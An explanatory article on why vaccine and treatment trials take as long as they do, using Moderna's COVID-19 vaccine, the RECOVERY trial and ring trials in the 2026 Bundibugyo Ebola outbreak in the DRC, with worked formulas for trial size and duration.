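A gun crew near Kyiv learns within seconds whether it has hit a drone, but nobody can tell whether a vaccine has protected a particular person, because most recipients would have stayed healthy that month anyway. Researchers have to compare how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine. In 2020, preparing and making this comparison took most of the 11 months between the publication of the new coronavirus's genetic sequence and the US authorisation of Moderna's vaccine.

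### Two days of design, 340 days of checking

Moderna's vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), which cells use as instructions for making the spike protein found on the surface of the virus. The immune system then learns to recognise the spike. To design the vaccine, researchers had to choose the genetic sequence for this protein. According to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*, the company and a US government laboratory settled on it two days after China shared the sequence of the virus.

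They could work so fast because Moderna already had a vaccine platform, a design and production process that can be reused for a new pathogen by swapping in its antigen. The COVID-19 vaccine was the company's tenth against an infectious disease to enter human trials.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | China shares the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Researchers fix the vaccine's design | 2 |
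| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 27 |
| 24 February | The tested batch leaves for the National Institutes of Health | 44 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | The large efficacy trial begins | 198 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first efficacy result | 310 |
| 30 November | Moderna asks for emergency authorisation | 324 |
| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it | 342 |

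Design took less than 1 per cent of the 342 days, and human testing and review took 81 per cent. The verification latency, counted from the finished design, was 340 days, so an instant design would have brought the vaccine forward by only two days.

Early estimates put the doubling time in Wuhan at roughly a week, and in March 2020 recorded cases in several countries doubled about every three days. At one doubling a week, cases would double almost 49 times in 340 days, and 33 doublings from a single infection would exceed the world's population. The epidemic slowed long before that because governments closed schools and workplaces and people avoided each other. These holding measures gained a lot of time. The world had about 170,000 confirmed cases when the first volunteer received a dose, and 71 million on 11 December, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved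 Product Review Memorandum* (2020). Confirmed cases therefore doubled every 31 days on average, and real infections probably grew more slowly, since countries were testing more people.

More than 296,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the time the FDA authorised the vaccine. The US death toll later passed 1.1 million, so most of the deaths came after authorisation.

### How long an efficacy trial takes

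In an efficacy trial, a computer randomly assigns volunteers to receive either the vaccine or a placebo, in this case salt water. The volunteers don't know which they received. They go on with their lives, and the researchers record who falls ill. Efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine lowers the rate of illness.

The strength of the evidence in a vaccine trial depends mainly on how many volunteers fall ill. Moderna's protocol, *A Phase 3, Randomized, Stratified, Observer-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2020), called for 151 cases. If the vaccine's true efficacy was 60 per cent, 151 cases would give the trial a 90 per cent chance of showing that efficacy was above 30 per cent.

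About 43 of the 151 cases should be in the vaccine group if efficacy is 60 per cent, and about 62 if it is 30 per cent. Chance typically shifts these numbers by about six, so researchers can usually tell the two efficacies apart. With only 15 cases, the expected numbers would be about four and six, which are too close to distinguish reliably.

The time needed to collect the cases is approximately

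*duration ≈ E ÷ [(N ÷ 2) × r × (2 − V)]*

where *E* is the number of cases needed, *N* the number of volunteers, *r* the monthly risk of illness in the control group and *V* the efficacy. Each month, the control group produces (N ÷ 2) × r cases. The vaccine group produces the same number multiplied by 1 − V, and adding the two gives the expression in square brackets.

Moderna planned for 30,000 volunteers and a risk of 0.75 per cent over six months, or 0.125 per cent a month. The control group would then have about 19 cases a month and the vaccine group 7.5, so 151 cases would take

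*151 ÷ (15,000 × 0.00125 × 1.4) ≈ 5.8 months*

With ten times the risk, the same trial would take about 18 days. Doubling the number of volunteers would halve the duration, but the researchers would have to recruit and vaccinate another 30,000 people.

*Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (Baden, El Sahly and colleagues, 2020) reports 56.5 COVID-19 cases per 1,000 person-years in the placebo group, or about 0.47 per cent a month, nearly four times the rate the trial had planned for. By 7 November, the trial had 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. It recorded another 101 in the next two weeks, more than in the previous 15 weeks, as infections surged across the United States. Of the 196 total cases, 185 were in the placebo group, which put the vaccine's efficacy at 94.1 per cent.

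A vaccine trial therefore runs fastest when the epidemic is at its worst, and the holding measures that protect the public also slow the trial. Researchers can partly avoid this delay by recruiting where infection is more likely. Moderna's protocol allowed the company to select trial sites by the local risk of infection, and Ebola researchers have used ring trials, which enrol the contacts of each confirmed case.

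### The time that more infections cannot save

Moderna's volunteers received their second dose 28 days after the first, and the researchers counted only cases that began at least 14 days after that. The first volunteers joined on 27 July, so no case among them could count before 7 September. No case among those who joined after 10 October could count by the cutoff of 21 November.

The second dose was necessary. In the first small trial, after one dose, fewer than half of the 45 volunteers had detectable neutralising antibodies, which stop the virus from infecting cells. After two doses, everyone tested had them. A one-dose vaccine avoids the four-week wait between doses. Johnson & Johnson tested one, but its efficacy was lower.

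FDA also required safety data covering a median of at least two months after the last dose. Most known serious side effects of vaccines begin within about six weeks, and a longer wait also shows whether protection fades quickly. The table assumes that all 30,000 volunteers join on the same day and that the vaccine is 60 per cent effective:

| Monthly risk in the control group | Days to collect 151 cases | With the 42 days before counting starts | Days until the safety data are ready |
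|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% (planned) | 175 | 217 | 89 |
| 0.47% (actual) | 46 | 88 | 89 |
| 1.25% (ten times the plan) | 18 | 60 | 89 |

At the actual risk of infection, the efficacy and safety data would have been ready at almost the same time. A worse epidemic would have produced an efficacy result a month earlier, but it would not have led to earlier authorisation.

By 25 November, 121 days after the trial began, the median follow-up was nine weeks. Allowing for the gap between doses, half of the volunteers must have joined within about a month. Recruitment, the gap between doses and the two months of follow-up therefore account for nearly all of the 121 days.

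Even this trial was too small to find rare side effects reliably. About 15,000 people received the vaccine, enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in 1 in 5,000 people. The vaccine's best-known serious side effect, inflammation of the heart muscle, is most common in young men. US authorities first estimated that it affected very roughly 1 in 25,000 of them after the second dose. Doctors found it only after millions of people had been vaccinated. No trial that can be completed during an epidemic could have found it reliably, so countries need to keep monitoring a vaccine after they authorise it.

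### RECOVERY found a treatment in 98 days

The RECOVERY trial, led by researchers at the University of Oxford, tested whether existing drugs could save patients in British hospitals. The researchers drafted the protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later. On 16 June, 98 days after the draft, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths.

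They had randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone:

| Patients' condition when they joined | Died within 28 days, usual care | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Receiving oxygen but not on a ventilator | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| Not receiving oxygen | 14.0% | 17.8% |
| All patients | 25.7% | 22.9% |

In the trial, dexamethasone cut the age-adjusted death rate by 17 per cent overall and by 36 per cent among patients on ventilators. Patients who did not need oxygen got no benefit and may have been harmed, though the apparent harm could be due to chance. The drug dampens the immune system, which helps when inflammation is damaging the lungs but may not help earlier in the illness. Doctors would have missed this distinction if they had given the steroid to everyone, or if the trial had reported only the average.

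About a quarter of RECOVERY patients under usual care died within four weeks, a rate about 200 times the monthly risk of illness that Moderna had planned for. RECOVERY needed a common outcome because a small effect takes more events to detect. Its dexamethasone comparison included 1,592 deaths, more than ten times the number of cases in Moderna's plan.

The researchers also did not have to make a new product or test its basic safety, and patients did not need weeks to build up immunity. Researchers kept the work for hospital staff to a minimum by using short online forms and following up through national health records, so that 176 hospitals could take part during a crisis. They compared several drugs with the same group of patients receiving usual care, so each comparison needed fewer people.

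The simple design had no placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was receiving the drug. Knowing this could have distorted judgements such as whether a patient felt better, but hardly a count of deaths. The short forms also recorded little about side effects, which mattered less for a familiar steroid than it would have for a new drug.

Hospitals already had dexamethasone in stock, and the British health service adopted it on the day of the announcement, so deployment took almost no time. But this route works only if an existing drug helps, and most of the drugs RECOVERY tested in its first year did not.

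### Overlapping phases and early manufacturing

Vaccine trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 measures the immune response in hundreds, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease. Companies usually finish and analyse each phase before they pay for the next.

Moderna overlapped the phases of its vaccine trials. Moderna (2020) announced the first phase 2 doses on 29 May, while researchers were still following the phase 1 volunteers. When phase 3 began, all 600 phase 2 volunteers had joined, but some were only just due for their second dose. Waiting for their antibody results would have delayed phase 3 by at least a month.

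Overlapping trial phases means that more people receive a vaccine before the earlier phase's results are complete, and that developers must choose a dose early. In phase 1, three of the 14 people who received a second dose of 250 micrograms had severe reactions, so Moderna had good reason to avoid that dose. It chose 100 micrograms for phase 3 before phase 2 had finished comparing that dose with 50 micrograms, and the two were later found to produce similar antibody levels. FDA's *CBER Assessment of a booster dose of Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* later considered a booster of half the original volume, or 50 micrograms. If Moderna had waited and chosen the lower dose, it might have vaccinated twice as many people with the same scarce supply in early 2021. That could have been worth more than the month it saved by not waiting, though nobody could have known this in July 2020.

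The US government and Moderna also paid for manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. *Moderna timeline*, published by Moderna's founding investor, Flagship Pioneering, lists a federal award of up to $483 million in April and a production agreement with the Swiss manufacturer Lonza in May. When phase 3 began, Moderna expected to produce at least 500 million doses a year starting in 2021.

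Manufacturing a vaccine before its trial ends shortens the wait afterwards, but the money is lost if the vaccine fails. Australia ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine but dropped it in December 2020, after it caused false positive results in HIV tests. Unused doses don't harm anyone's health, so this shortcut had the smallest downside of those tried in 2020. It was clearly worth the money when COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day.

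### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus. This raises *r* in the formula from a fraction of a per cent a month to perhaps one half within days.

Researchers in Britain carried out the first deliberate infections with the new coronavirus in March 2021, without testing a vaccine. They put a small dose of virus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29. Of the 34 whose results they analysed, 18 became infected, and none became seriously ill. At that infection rate, about 40 people in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a vaccine that prevents 60 per cent of infections from one that does nothing, whereas Moderna's trial needed 30,000 people.

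A challenge trial of Moderna's vaccine would have taken about two months, because the volunteers would still have needed both doses and time to respond to them. With only eighty people, the trial would also have provided almost no evidence about rare side effects, so a large safety trial would have had to run at the same time and still meet the two-month follow-up rule.

Challenge trial results are also harder to apply to older people, who most need protection. Researchers recruit young, healthy volunteers because the virus is least dangerous to them, and older people often respond less well to vaccines. In Moderna's trial, efficacy was 95.6 per cent in people under 65 and 86.4 per cent in those 65 and over. A challenge trial in young adults could not have measured this difference or shown whether the vaccine prevents severe disease.

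Supporters argued in 2020 that young volunteers could knowingly accept a small risk for a large public benefit, as kidney donors do. The argument is reasonable, and the British study suggests that the risk was small. But in the spring of 2020 doctors had no reliable treatment and knew little about lasting effects, so volunteers could not have known how large the risk was.

Preparing a challenge trial took so long that several vaccines were already in use by the time researchers infected the first volunteer. They had to grow the virus to medical standards, set up isolation rooms, and find a dose that infects people without making them very ill. A challenge trial ready by the summer of 2020 could have shown earlier which vaccines deserved large trials. It would have been even more valuable in a fading epidemic, where an ordinary trial might never collect enough cases.

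### Antibody levels instead of cases

Researchers can measure antibodies a few weeks after vaccination, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Moderna had these measurements from its first volunteers by the summer of 2020. After two doses, their antibody levels were at least as high as those of many people who had recovered from COVID-19, but nobody knew what level was enough to protect someone.

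Researchers later used data from the efficacy trial to compare antibody levels in vaccinated volunteers who became ill with levels in those who did not. They estimated an efficacy of 78 per cent for people with low levels of neutralising antibodies, 91 per cent for levels ten times as high, and 96 per cent for levels a hundred times as high.

Regulators could then judge updated versions of the same vaccine by the antibody response they produced. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, reports in *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) that Moderna's update for the omicron variant took nine weeks from the change of strain to approval. The original vaccine took 49 weeks from design to authorisation.

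This probably refers to the version of the COVID-19 vaccine that the FDA authorised on 31 August 2022, nine weeks after it had asked manufacturers to target two newer types of omicron. The FDA relied on antibody measurements from about 600 people in a trial of an earlier omicron update, and on animal tests of the new version. It had no efficacy data or human antibody data for the new version.

That was a sensible risk for a small change to a vaccine that hundreds of millions of people had already received. The production process and dose range were familiar, so the main uncertainty was how much extra protection the new version would give. If it gave none, people would still have received a booster similar to the old one.

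The same evidence is much weaker for a new vaccine. In early trials, the German company CureVac's mRNA vaccine produced antibody levels similar to those of recovered patients, but its efficacy in a large trial was only 48 per cent. New variants explain part of the difference from Moderna's result, but the dose and the design of the mRNA probably mattered too. CureVac withdrew its application for approval in October 2021.

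### Should countries have released vaccines earlier?

Some people argued in 2020 that governments should offer vaccines before efficacy trials finished. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August, when it had been tested on 76 people and had not completed an efficacy trial. China gave unproven vaccines to soldiers and selected workers that summer.

The case for releasing a vaccine early is that delay also causes deaths. About half of the Americans who had died of COVID-19 by 11 December 2020 died after Moderna's efficacy trial began. Even a few million doses could have protected the residents of US nursing homes, who accounted for more than a third of the deaths.

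Beattie's rule for software patches gives a rough idea of who should have accepted the risk of an unproven vaccine. Suppose a 75-year-old has a 1 per cent chance of infection each month and a 5 per cent chance of dying if infected. The vaccine has an even chance of being 90 per cent effective and otherwise does nothing. Getting it four months earlier lowers this person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,100, so it is worth taking if the chance that it kills them is smaller than that. For a 25-year-old whose chance of dying from an infection is 0.01 per cent, the vaccine's risk of death would have to be below about 1 in 550,000.

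Phase 1 of Moderna's trial could not establish either limit. If 45 people have no serious side effects, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 15. By July, more than 1,900 people had joined trials of Moderna's vaccines against infectious diseases. Even if none had died from a vaccine, that would rule out only death rates above about 1 in 600. A 75-year-old might reasonably have relied on the good safety record of vaccines in general for further assurance, but the argument for a 25-year-old doing so was much weaker.

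Doctors widely used hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, against COVID-19 before trials had established whether it worked. It had blocked the virus in laboratory dishes, and on 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised it for certain hospital patients. British health authorities instead urged doctors to enrol patients in trials. On 5 June, the RECOVERY trial reported that the drug did not help, and the FDA withdrew its authorisation on 15 June. In the trial's final figures, 27 per cent of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25 per cent of those under usual care.

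Convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood, had a similar history. By August 2020, more than 70,000 Americans had received it through a programme with no control group, so researchers could not tell how many would have survived without it. RECOVERY randomly assigned about 11,500 patients to receive plasma or not, and 24 per cent of each group died. A later trial found that plasma could help people who received it within days of their first symptoms, before they needed hospital care. If the American programme had randomly assigned even a tenth of its patients, doctors might have learned much sooner which patients to study.

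Healthy people also have to be willing to take a vaccine. In October 2020, two senior FDA officials argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020) that confidence in a vaccine would depend on the rigour of the criteria, including the length of follow-up. According to FDA slides (FDA, 2020), the agency's outside advisers broadly agreed that it should not go below its two-month standard, and some doubted that two months was enough. The slides also list the speed of development as a reason for public hesitancy.

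Regulatory Focus' *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes reports that the White House had tried to block the two-month rule, and CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* notes that the rule probably prevented an authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November. The rule made little difference to whether Moderna could be authorised before the election, because the data for its first efficacy result ran to 7 November. Median follow-up was then seven weeks, so the rule delayed Moderna by a couple of weeks at most.

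Russia's experience fits the worry that early approval reduces trust. A large trial later reported an efficacy of 91.6 per cent for Sputnik V, though outside scientists questioned the data. Yet in a poll in early 2021, about 62 per cent of Russians did not want the vaccine. The early approval did not necessarily cause this reluctance, since Russians may have had other reasons to distrust their government.

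In July 2020, a government considering early release would have had to choose among several candidates with promising antibody results, without knowing that Moderna's would work. Releasing a vaccine on those results could have let through a less effective one like CureVac's. People who received a weak vaccine might then have taken more risks, believing themselves protected, and might have been reluctant to accept a better one.

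Early release can also prevent a trial from collecting the evidence needed to correct a mistake, because few people will stay in a placebo group once they can get the vaccine elsewhere. Moderna had planned to wait 25 months before telling volunteers which injection they had received. After the authorisation, it offered the vaccine to the placebo group, and the median blinded follow-up was 5.3 months. If the vaccine had been authorised and offered to the placebo group in August, the trial might not have produced an efficacy result.

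A government could have avoided much of this loss by offering the first spare doses only to people at high risk and drawing lots to decide who received them first. Some people would have had to wait anyway because there were too few doses, and researchers could have compared them with those already vaccinated. People would have known whether they had received the vaccine, unlike in a blinded trial, and might have behaved differently, so deaths and hospital admissions would have been more reliable measures than mild illness. For nursing homes in the autumn of 2020, this would probably have been better than waiting for the full result or releasing the vaccine without a control group, if Moderna could have supplied the doses without taking them from its trial.

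## The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak

In 2021, after the world had waited 11 months for COVID-19 vaccines, the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe, effective and accessible vaccines, drugs and tests within 100 days of a pandemic threat. The response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) fell far short of this target. On day 100, according to CEPI, two vaccines against the virus were in phase 1 and nobody had begun an efficacy trial.

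Several related viruses cause Ebola disease. The only licensed vaccine, Ervebo, protects against the most common one, Zaire virus. The 2026 outbreak comes from Bundibugyo virus, which had caused two known outbreaks before, in Uganda in 2007 and in the DRC in 2012. allAfrica's *What Is the Bundibugyo Virus Disease?* (2026) reports 59 cases in the 2012 outbreak, 34 of them fatal. People catch the virus from the body fluids of someone who is ill or has died. They fall ill 2 to 21 days later and aren't infectious until then, so health workers who know a patient's contacts can isolate them before they infect anyone.

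### 197 days to a trial of a matched vaccine

On 5 May, social media posts reported about 50 deaths in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province, according to a timeline from NITAG Resource Center (2026), a website for national vaccine advisers. A response team set out on 12 May. By 14 May, a laboratory had found an Ebola virus other than Zaire in 8 of 13 samples, and sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo the next day. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 17 May, which is day 0 below.

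| Date in 2026 | Day | Event | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 61 | Oxford's phase 1 trial has opened | 2,124 (16 July) | 823 |
| 31 July | 75 | WHO's advisers recommend an efficacy trial of Ervebo | 3,605 (30 July) | 1,587 |
| By mid-August | up to 91 | Volunteers have received the first doses of Oxford's and Moderna's vaccines | 4,665 (12 August) | 2,184 |
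| 25 August | 100 | Both vaccines are still in phase 1 | 5,794 (26 August) | 2,786 |
| 23 October | 159 | The Tumaini efficacy trial opens with Ervebo | 9,704 (20 October) | 4,687 |
| 30 November | 197 | Oxford's vaccine enters Tumaini | 12,366 (29 November) | 6,082 |

The July counts come from ANRS (2026), a French agency for research on infectious diseases, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The August and October counts come from WHO (2026) and WHO's *Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026). For the end of November, Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) gives WHO's figures and the Congolese health ministry's slightly lower count of 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths.

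Some sources count from a different day. allAfrica dates the emergency to 16 May, and ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) uses data up to 22 August for its day 100. CEPI says the first people received Oxford's vaccine within 12 weeks and Moderna's within 13, but the timelines in its charts start from the first report to WHO, probably in early May. The first injections therefore took place between late July and mid-August.

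In the second half of July, confirmed cases doubled in about 18 days, though better testing may account for some of the rise. Since late August, the outbreak has caused a fairly steady 500 cases and 240 deaths a week. More than half of confirmed cases came after day 100, so a vaccine that met the mission's target could still have protected many people.

### What took so long

The Serum Institute of India, which makes Oxford's vaccine, could make doses much faster than anyone could show that they worked. It produced doses for the trials within two weeks of receiving the materials. By the end of November, it had made about 620,000 doses, according to a statement from the trial's partners published by allAfrica (2026).

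Even the first injections took longer than they might have. Moderna injected its first COVID-19 volunteer about 11 weeks after the first report to WHO, and its Bundibugyo vaccine took at least two weeks longer to reach that stage. CEPI notes that nobody had substantial data on Bundibugyo vaccines made with the fast platforms. Laboratories in the region had blood samples from survivors and methods for measuring antibodies, but they lost time arranging transport and agreements to move the samples across borders. Few laboratories can test Ebola vaccines on monkeys, and access to them was limited at first.

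In May, WHO's experts considered a single-dose vaccine from IAVI, a non-profit research organisation, the most promising. But it would need seven to nine months before an efficacy trial, according to WHO (2026). CEPI's *Three vaccine designs in the race to contain Bundibugyo Ebola* explains that nobody had yet made the stock of virus from which a manufacturer grows the vaccine. The experts thought Oxford's vaccine could be ready for an efficacy trial in two to three months, but it took six.

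Ervebo had none of these problems. It was licensed, hundreds of thousands of people had received it, and there was a stockpile. Yet its trial began only on day 159. WHO's advisers needed some of that time to review new experiments on monkeys and ferrets before recommending the trial at a meeting on 31 July (WHO, 2026). Another 84 days passed before the first participant received a dose. ANRS's *Filovirus CORC Review of Available Data on Ebola Vaccine Cross-Immunity* (2026) gives one reason for the delay. In June, a late-stage trial of Ebola vaccines had no sponsor (the institution responsible for a trial) because WHO was no longer willing to take on the role. The DRC's national biomedical institute and the University of Antwerp eventually did so.

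Some delays were also biological, since phase 1 volunteers need weeks to develop an immune response. But researchers could have run phase 1 years before the outbreak. On that view, almost all the work that filled the 197 days before Oxford's vaccine entered Tumaini could have been done in advance.

Before this outbreak, Bundibugyo virus was a poor candidate for tens of millions of dollars in funding, because its previous outbreak had 59 known cases and there are many other rare viruses. CEPI therefore recommends preparing for whole families of viruses, so that work on one virus also helps with its relatives.

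Better laboratory preparation wouldn't have ended the fighting in eastern DRC. About a million displaced people live in Ituri, and in November battles between the army and rebels kept health teams away from some communities. The joint African and WHO response plan was also short of money. By late August, it had received $333 million of the $518 million it needed.

### How a ring trial works

Even in an outbreak of this size, most people in the DRC never meet an Ebola patient, so a trial in the general population would record very few cases. In a ring trial, researchers instead start from each laboratory-confirmed case. They list the people who had contact with the patient, and often the contacts of those contacts, and invite them to join the trial. These people form one ring.

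In Guinea in 2015, researchers tested Ervebo against Zaire virus in this way. A computer assigned each whole ring to vaccination either immediately or 21 days later, so everyone eligible could eventually get the vaccine. They then compared how many people in each group fell ill, counting only cases that began ten or more days after assignment because people who fell ill earlier had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could protect them.

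The number of rings a trial needs in each group is approximately

*10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] ÷ m*

where *p₁* is the share of unvaccinated people who fall ill, *p₂* the share of vaccinated people who do, and *m* the number of people in a ring. The factor 10.5 gives the trial a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The last unknown, *ρ*, measures how alike the members of a ring are. If one family holds an unsafe funeral, many of its members may fall ill together, so fifty people in one ring provide less evidence than fifty strangers.

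The planners in Guinea assumed that 2 per cent of unvaccinated people would fall ill, that a ring would have 50 members, and that *ρ* was 0.05. If the vaccine prevents 70 per cent of cases, *p₂* is 0.6 per cent. The first part of the formula then gives about 1,370 people per group. The correction for similarity between ring members multiplies this by 3.45, and dividing by 50 gives 95 rings per group. Course slides from SISMID (2017), a summer school on the statistics of infectious diseases, give the same figure for a vaccine of this efficacy and 36 rings per group for a perfect one. The slides' estimate for an ordinary trial in the West African population is about 21,000 people per group, more than four times as many as in the 95 rings.

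The researchers in Guinea had 90 rings by their interim analysis at about 16 weeks, or roughly six a week. After the tenth day, 16 people in the delayed group had fallen ill, compared with nobody in the group vaccinated immediately. The researchers stopped the random assignment and offered the vaccine to every ring immediately. The vaccine clearly worked, although with only 16 cases its true efficacy could have been noticeably below 100 per cent.

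The same assumptions show how the number of rings sets the length of a trial:

| True efficacy | Rings needed in both groups | Time at 6 rings a week | Time at 20 rings a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 70% | 190 | 32 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 40% | about 710 | over 2 years | 36 weeks |

Researchers also have to follow the last rings for about another month. At Guinea's pace, a trial of a 70 per cent effective vaccine would miss the 100-day target even if it began on day 0, but at 20 rings a week it would just about meet the target.

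### The Tumaini trial

The Tumaini trial tests several vaccines. It enrols people who had contact with a confirmed patient between 1 and 21 days earlier, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*. The Straits Times' *Ebola vaccine trial begins in Democratic Republic of Congo* reports that pregnant women and children from the age of 12 can take part. Moderna's vaccine was due to join the trial soon after Oxford's, and doses of the Moderna vaccine had reached the DRC by the end of November.

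The Tumaini trial began slowly, with two rings in the first few days and four soon afterwards. WHO expects results in early 2027, according to an announcement published by allAfrica. That timetable is ambitious for Oxford's vaccine. If the vaccine is 70 per cent effective and Tumaini resembles the Guinea trial, researchers would need about 15 new rings a week from 30 November, two and a half times the pace in Guinea, to have an answer by the end of March.

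A trial of Ervebo may need even more rings. Clinical Trials Arena's *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* reports that WHO's advisers warned the vaccine might do little to prevent illness or spread but could still prevent deaths. About half of the confirmed patients die, so a trial that counts deaths needs roughly twice as many rings as one that counts cases to detect the same percentage effect.

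The DRC was recording 400 to 500 new cases a week in November, and each patient could in theory be the centre of a ring. But researchers have to learn of the patient early, list the contacts, find them and persuade them to join. About two thirds of confirmed deaths occur outside treatment centres, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). By the time a team hears of such a death, many of the contacts may already be infected.

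### Uganda's outbreak ended too soon for an answer

When an outbreak of Sudan virus, another relative of Zaire, began in Uganda in September 2022, a candidate vaccine already existed, but the outbreak ended before anyone could start a trial. Graphic Online's *Uganda begins Ebola vaccine trial after new outbreak* reports that the 2022 outbreak killed more than 70 people.

By the next outbreak, IAVI had tested its vaccine on healthy Americans and stored doses in Uganda. The authorities confirmed the first case on 30 January 2025, and researchers vaccinated the first contacts four days later, on 3 February. IAVI (2025) credits the stored doses with making this possible. Stored doses are not enough on their own, since the DRC had Ervebo in August 2026 but did not begin vaccinating until late October. Researchers also need trained staff, a sponsor, and a trial plan that local regulators can approve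 at once.

The 2025 outbreak infected 14 people and killed four (Hawkins, 2025, *WHO declares end of Ebola outbreak in Democratic Republic of Congo*). Fourteen patients can produce at most 14 rings, but a trial needs about 72 to show that even a perfect vaccine works. The trial could provide more evidence about safety and immune responses, but it had no realistic chance of showing whether the vaccine protects people.

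This was much better for Uganda, and nobody should let an outbreak grow for the sake of a trial. But it means that other measures usually have to fail before researchers can prove that an Ebola vaccine works. They could combine rings from several outbreaks. With 14 patients in each, though, they would need 14 outbreaks to show that a vaccine with 70 per cent efficacy works, and Uganda has had six outbreaks of Sudan virus in its history.

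Regulators could instead rely on animal tests and antibody levels, as they did for updated COVID-19 vaccines. For Ebola, nobody has established which antibody level protects a person. Tumaini could provide the data to find that level, as Moderna's efficacy trial did for COVID-19, if enough vaccinated people fall ill. An efficacy result for Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine might also make regulators more willing to trust similar vaccines against Sudan virus, though they would still have doubts specific to each virus.

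### Isolation, contact tracing and care

Until a vaccine is proven, health workers have to rely on isolating patients, watching their contacts for 21 days, and burying the dead without letting mourners touch the body. Hospitals give supportive care, such as fluids and treatment for other infections, which improves a patient's chances of survival even without a drug against the virus.

These measures work when teams can reach nearly every contact. Uganda recorded 20 Bundibugyo cases in 2026 and ended its outbreak without a vaccine. A traveller brought the virus into Kenya in October. All eight people who had fallen ill by 20 October were already listed as the traveller's contacts, and WHO saw no sign of wider spread.

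In the DRC, the same measures have stopped rapid transmission in Mongbwalu and several other early centres, and halved the number of new cases in Bunia, Ituri's capital. The country now has about 2,000 treatment beds, and teams carry out almost 90 per cent of registered burials safely. But the virus has spread to new places, reaching 67 health zones in eight provinces by mid-November. On one day in August, teams saw 82 per cent of the 26,850 contacts they were supposed to check. The other 4,759 could have started many new chains of infection, and the contact list never included everyone exposed. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that health workers were still finding new patients whom nobody had been monitoring.

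The holding measures have gained time, though they have imposed a heavy burden. They turned an outbreak that was doubling in under three weeks into one with a roughly constant number of new cases each week, but they haven't brought that number close to zero.

Researchers could start testing treatments much sooner than vaccines. A WHO trial called PARTNERS enrolled its first patients on 2 July, day 46, and had more than 250 by late August. It compares an antibody treatment, the antiviral remdesivir, and the two together. Like RECOVERY, it enrols people who are already ill and measures whether they survive, so a few hundred patients can provide useful evidence. Researchers are also testing whether a pill, obeldesivir, can stop recently exposed people from falling ill.

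### Should people get Ervebo before the result?

In August, the DRC requested Ervebo from the global emergency stockpile and received an initial 70,000 doses, according to WHO (2026). It set aside 20,000 for the trial and 50,000 for health and other frontline workers, and began vaccinating health workers on 27 August. Four days later, WHO (2026) repeated in new guidance that people should receive Ervebo against Bundibugyo only as part of research. Global Issues' *WHO Announces New Ebola Vaccine Guidelines for the DRC* (2026) explains that such research could include wider use in a serious outbreak, with a clear safety plan.

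Limited evidence suggests that Ervebo protects against Bundibugyo virus. The vaccine protected some monkeys in small experiments. In people, it produces antibodies that recognise Bundibugyo virus, but at a tenth or less of the level it produces against Zaire virus. More than 300,000 people in the affected parts of the DRC received Ervebo in earlier outbreaks, so researchers can check whether vaccinated people are less likely to be among the current patients. But this comparison could easily mislead in either direction, because health workers were more likely to get the vaccine and are also more likely to be exposed to the virus, and some people were vaccinated more than five years ago.

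The case for vaccinating health workers anyway rests on how dangerous their work is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nurse has a 1 per cent chance of infection over three months and that half of those infected die. If there is a one in three chance that Ervebo halves the risk of death, and a two in three chance that it does nothing, vaccinating 1,200 nurses prevents one death on average. The vaccine's safety record is good enough that its side effects are very unlikely to outweigh such a benefit.

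False confidence is a much more serious objection. In the example, Ervebo lowers a nurse's risk of death by a sixth on average. If vaccinated nurses took less care and their infections rose by 20 per cent, the benefit would disappear. WHO therefore wants communities told clearly that the vaccine doesn't replace other precautions. As with the early COVID-19 vaccines, a weak vaccine could also put people off a better one, and many in the region already distrust health teams. Doses used against Bundibugyo are also unavailable for the next Zaire outbreak until the manufacturer replaces them.

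The argument in favour seems stronger for health workers, because they understand the uncertainty better than most and face the greatest risk. It is much weaker for the general public, since they are less likely to be exposed to the virus and a mass campaign would use up far more of the stockpile.

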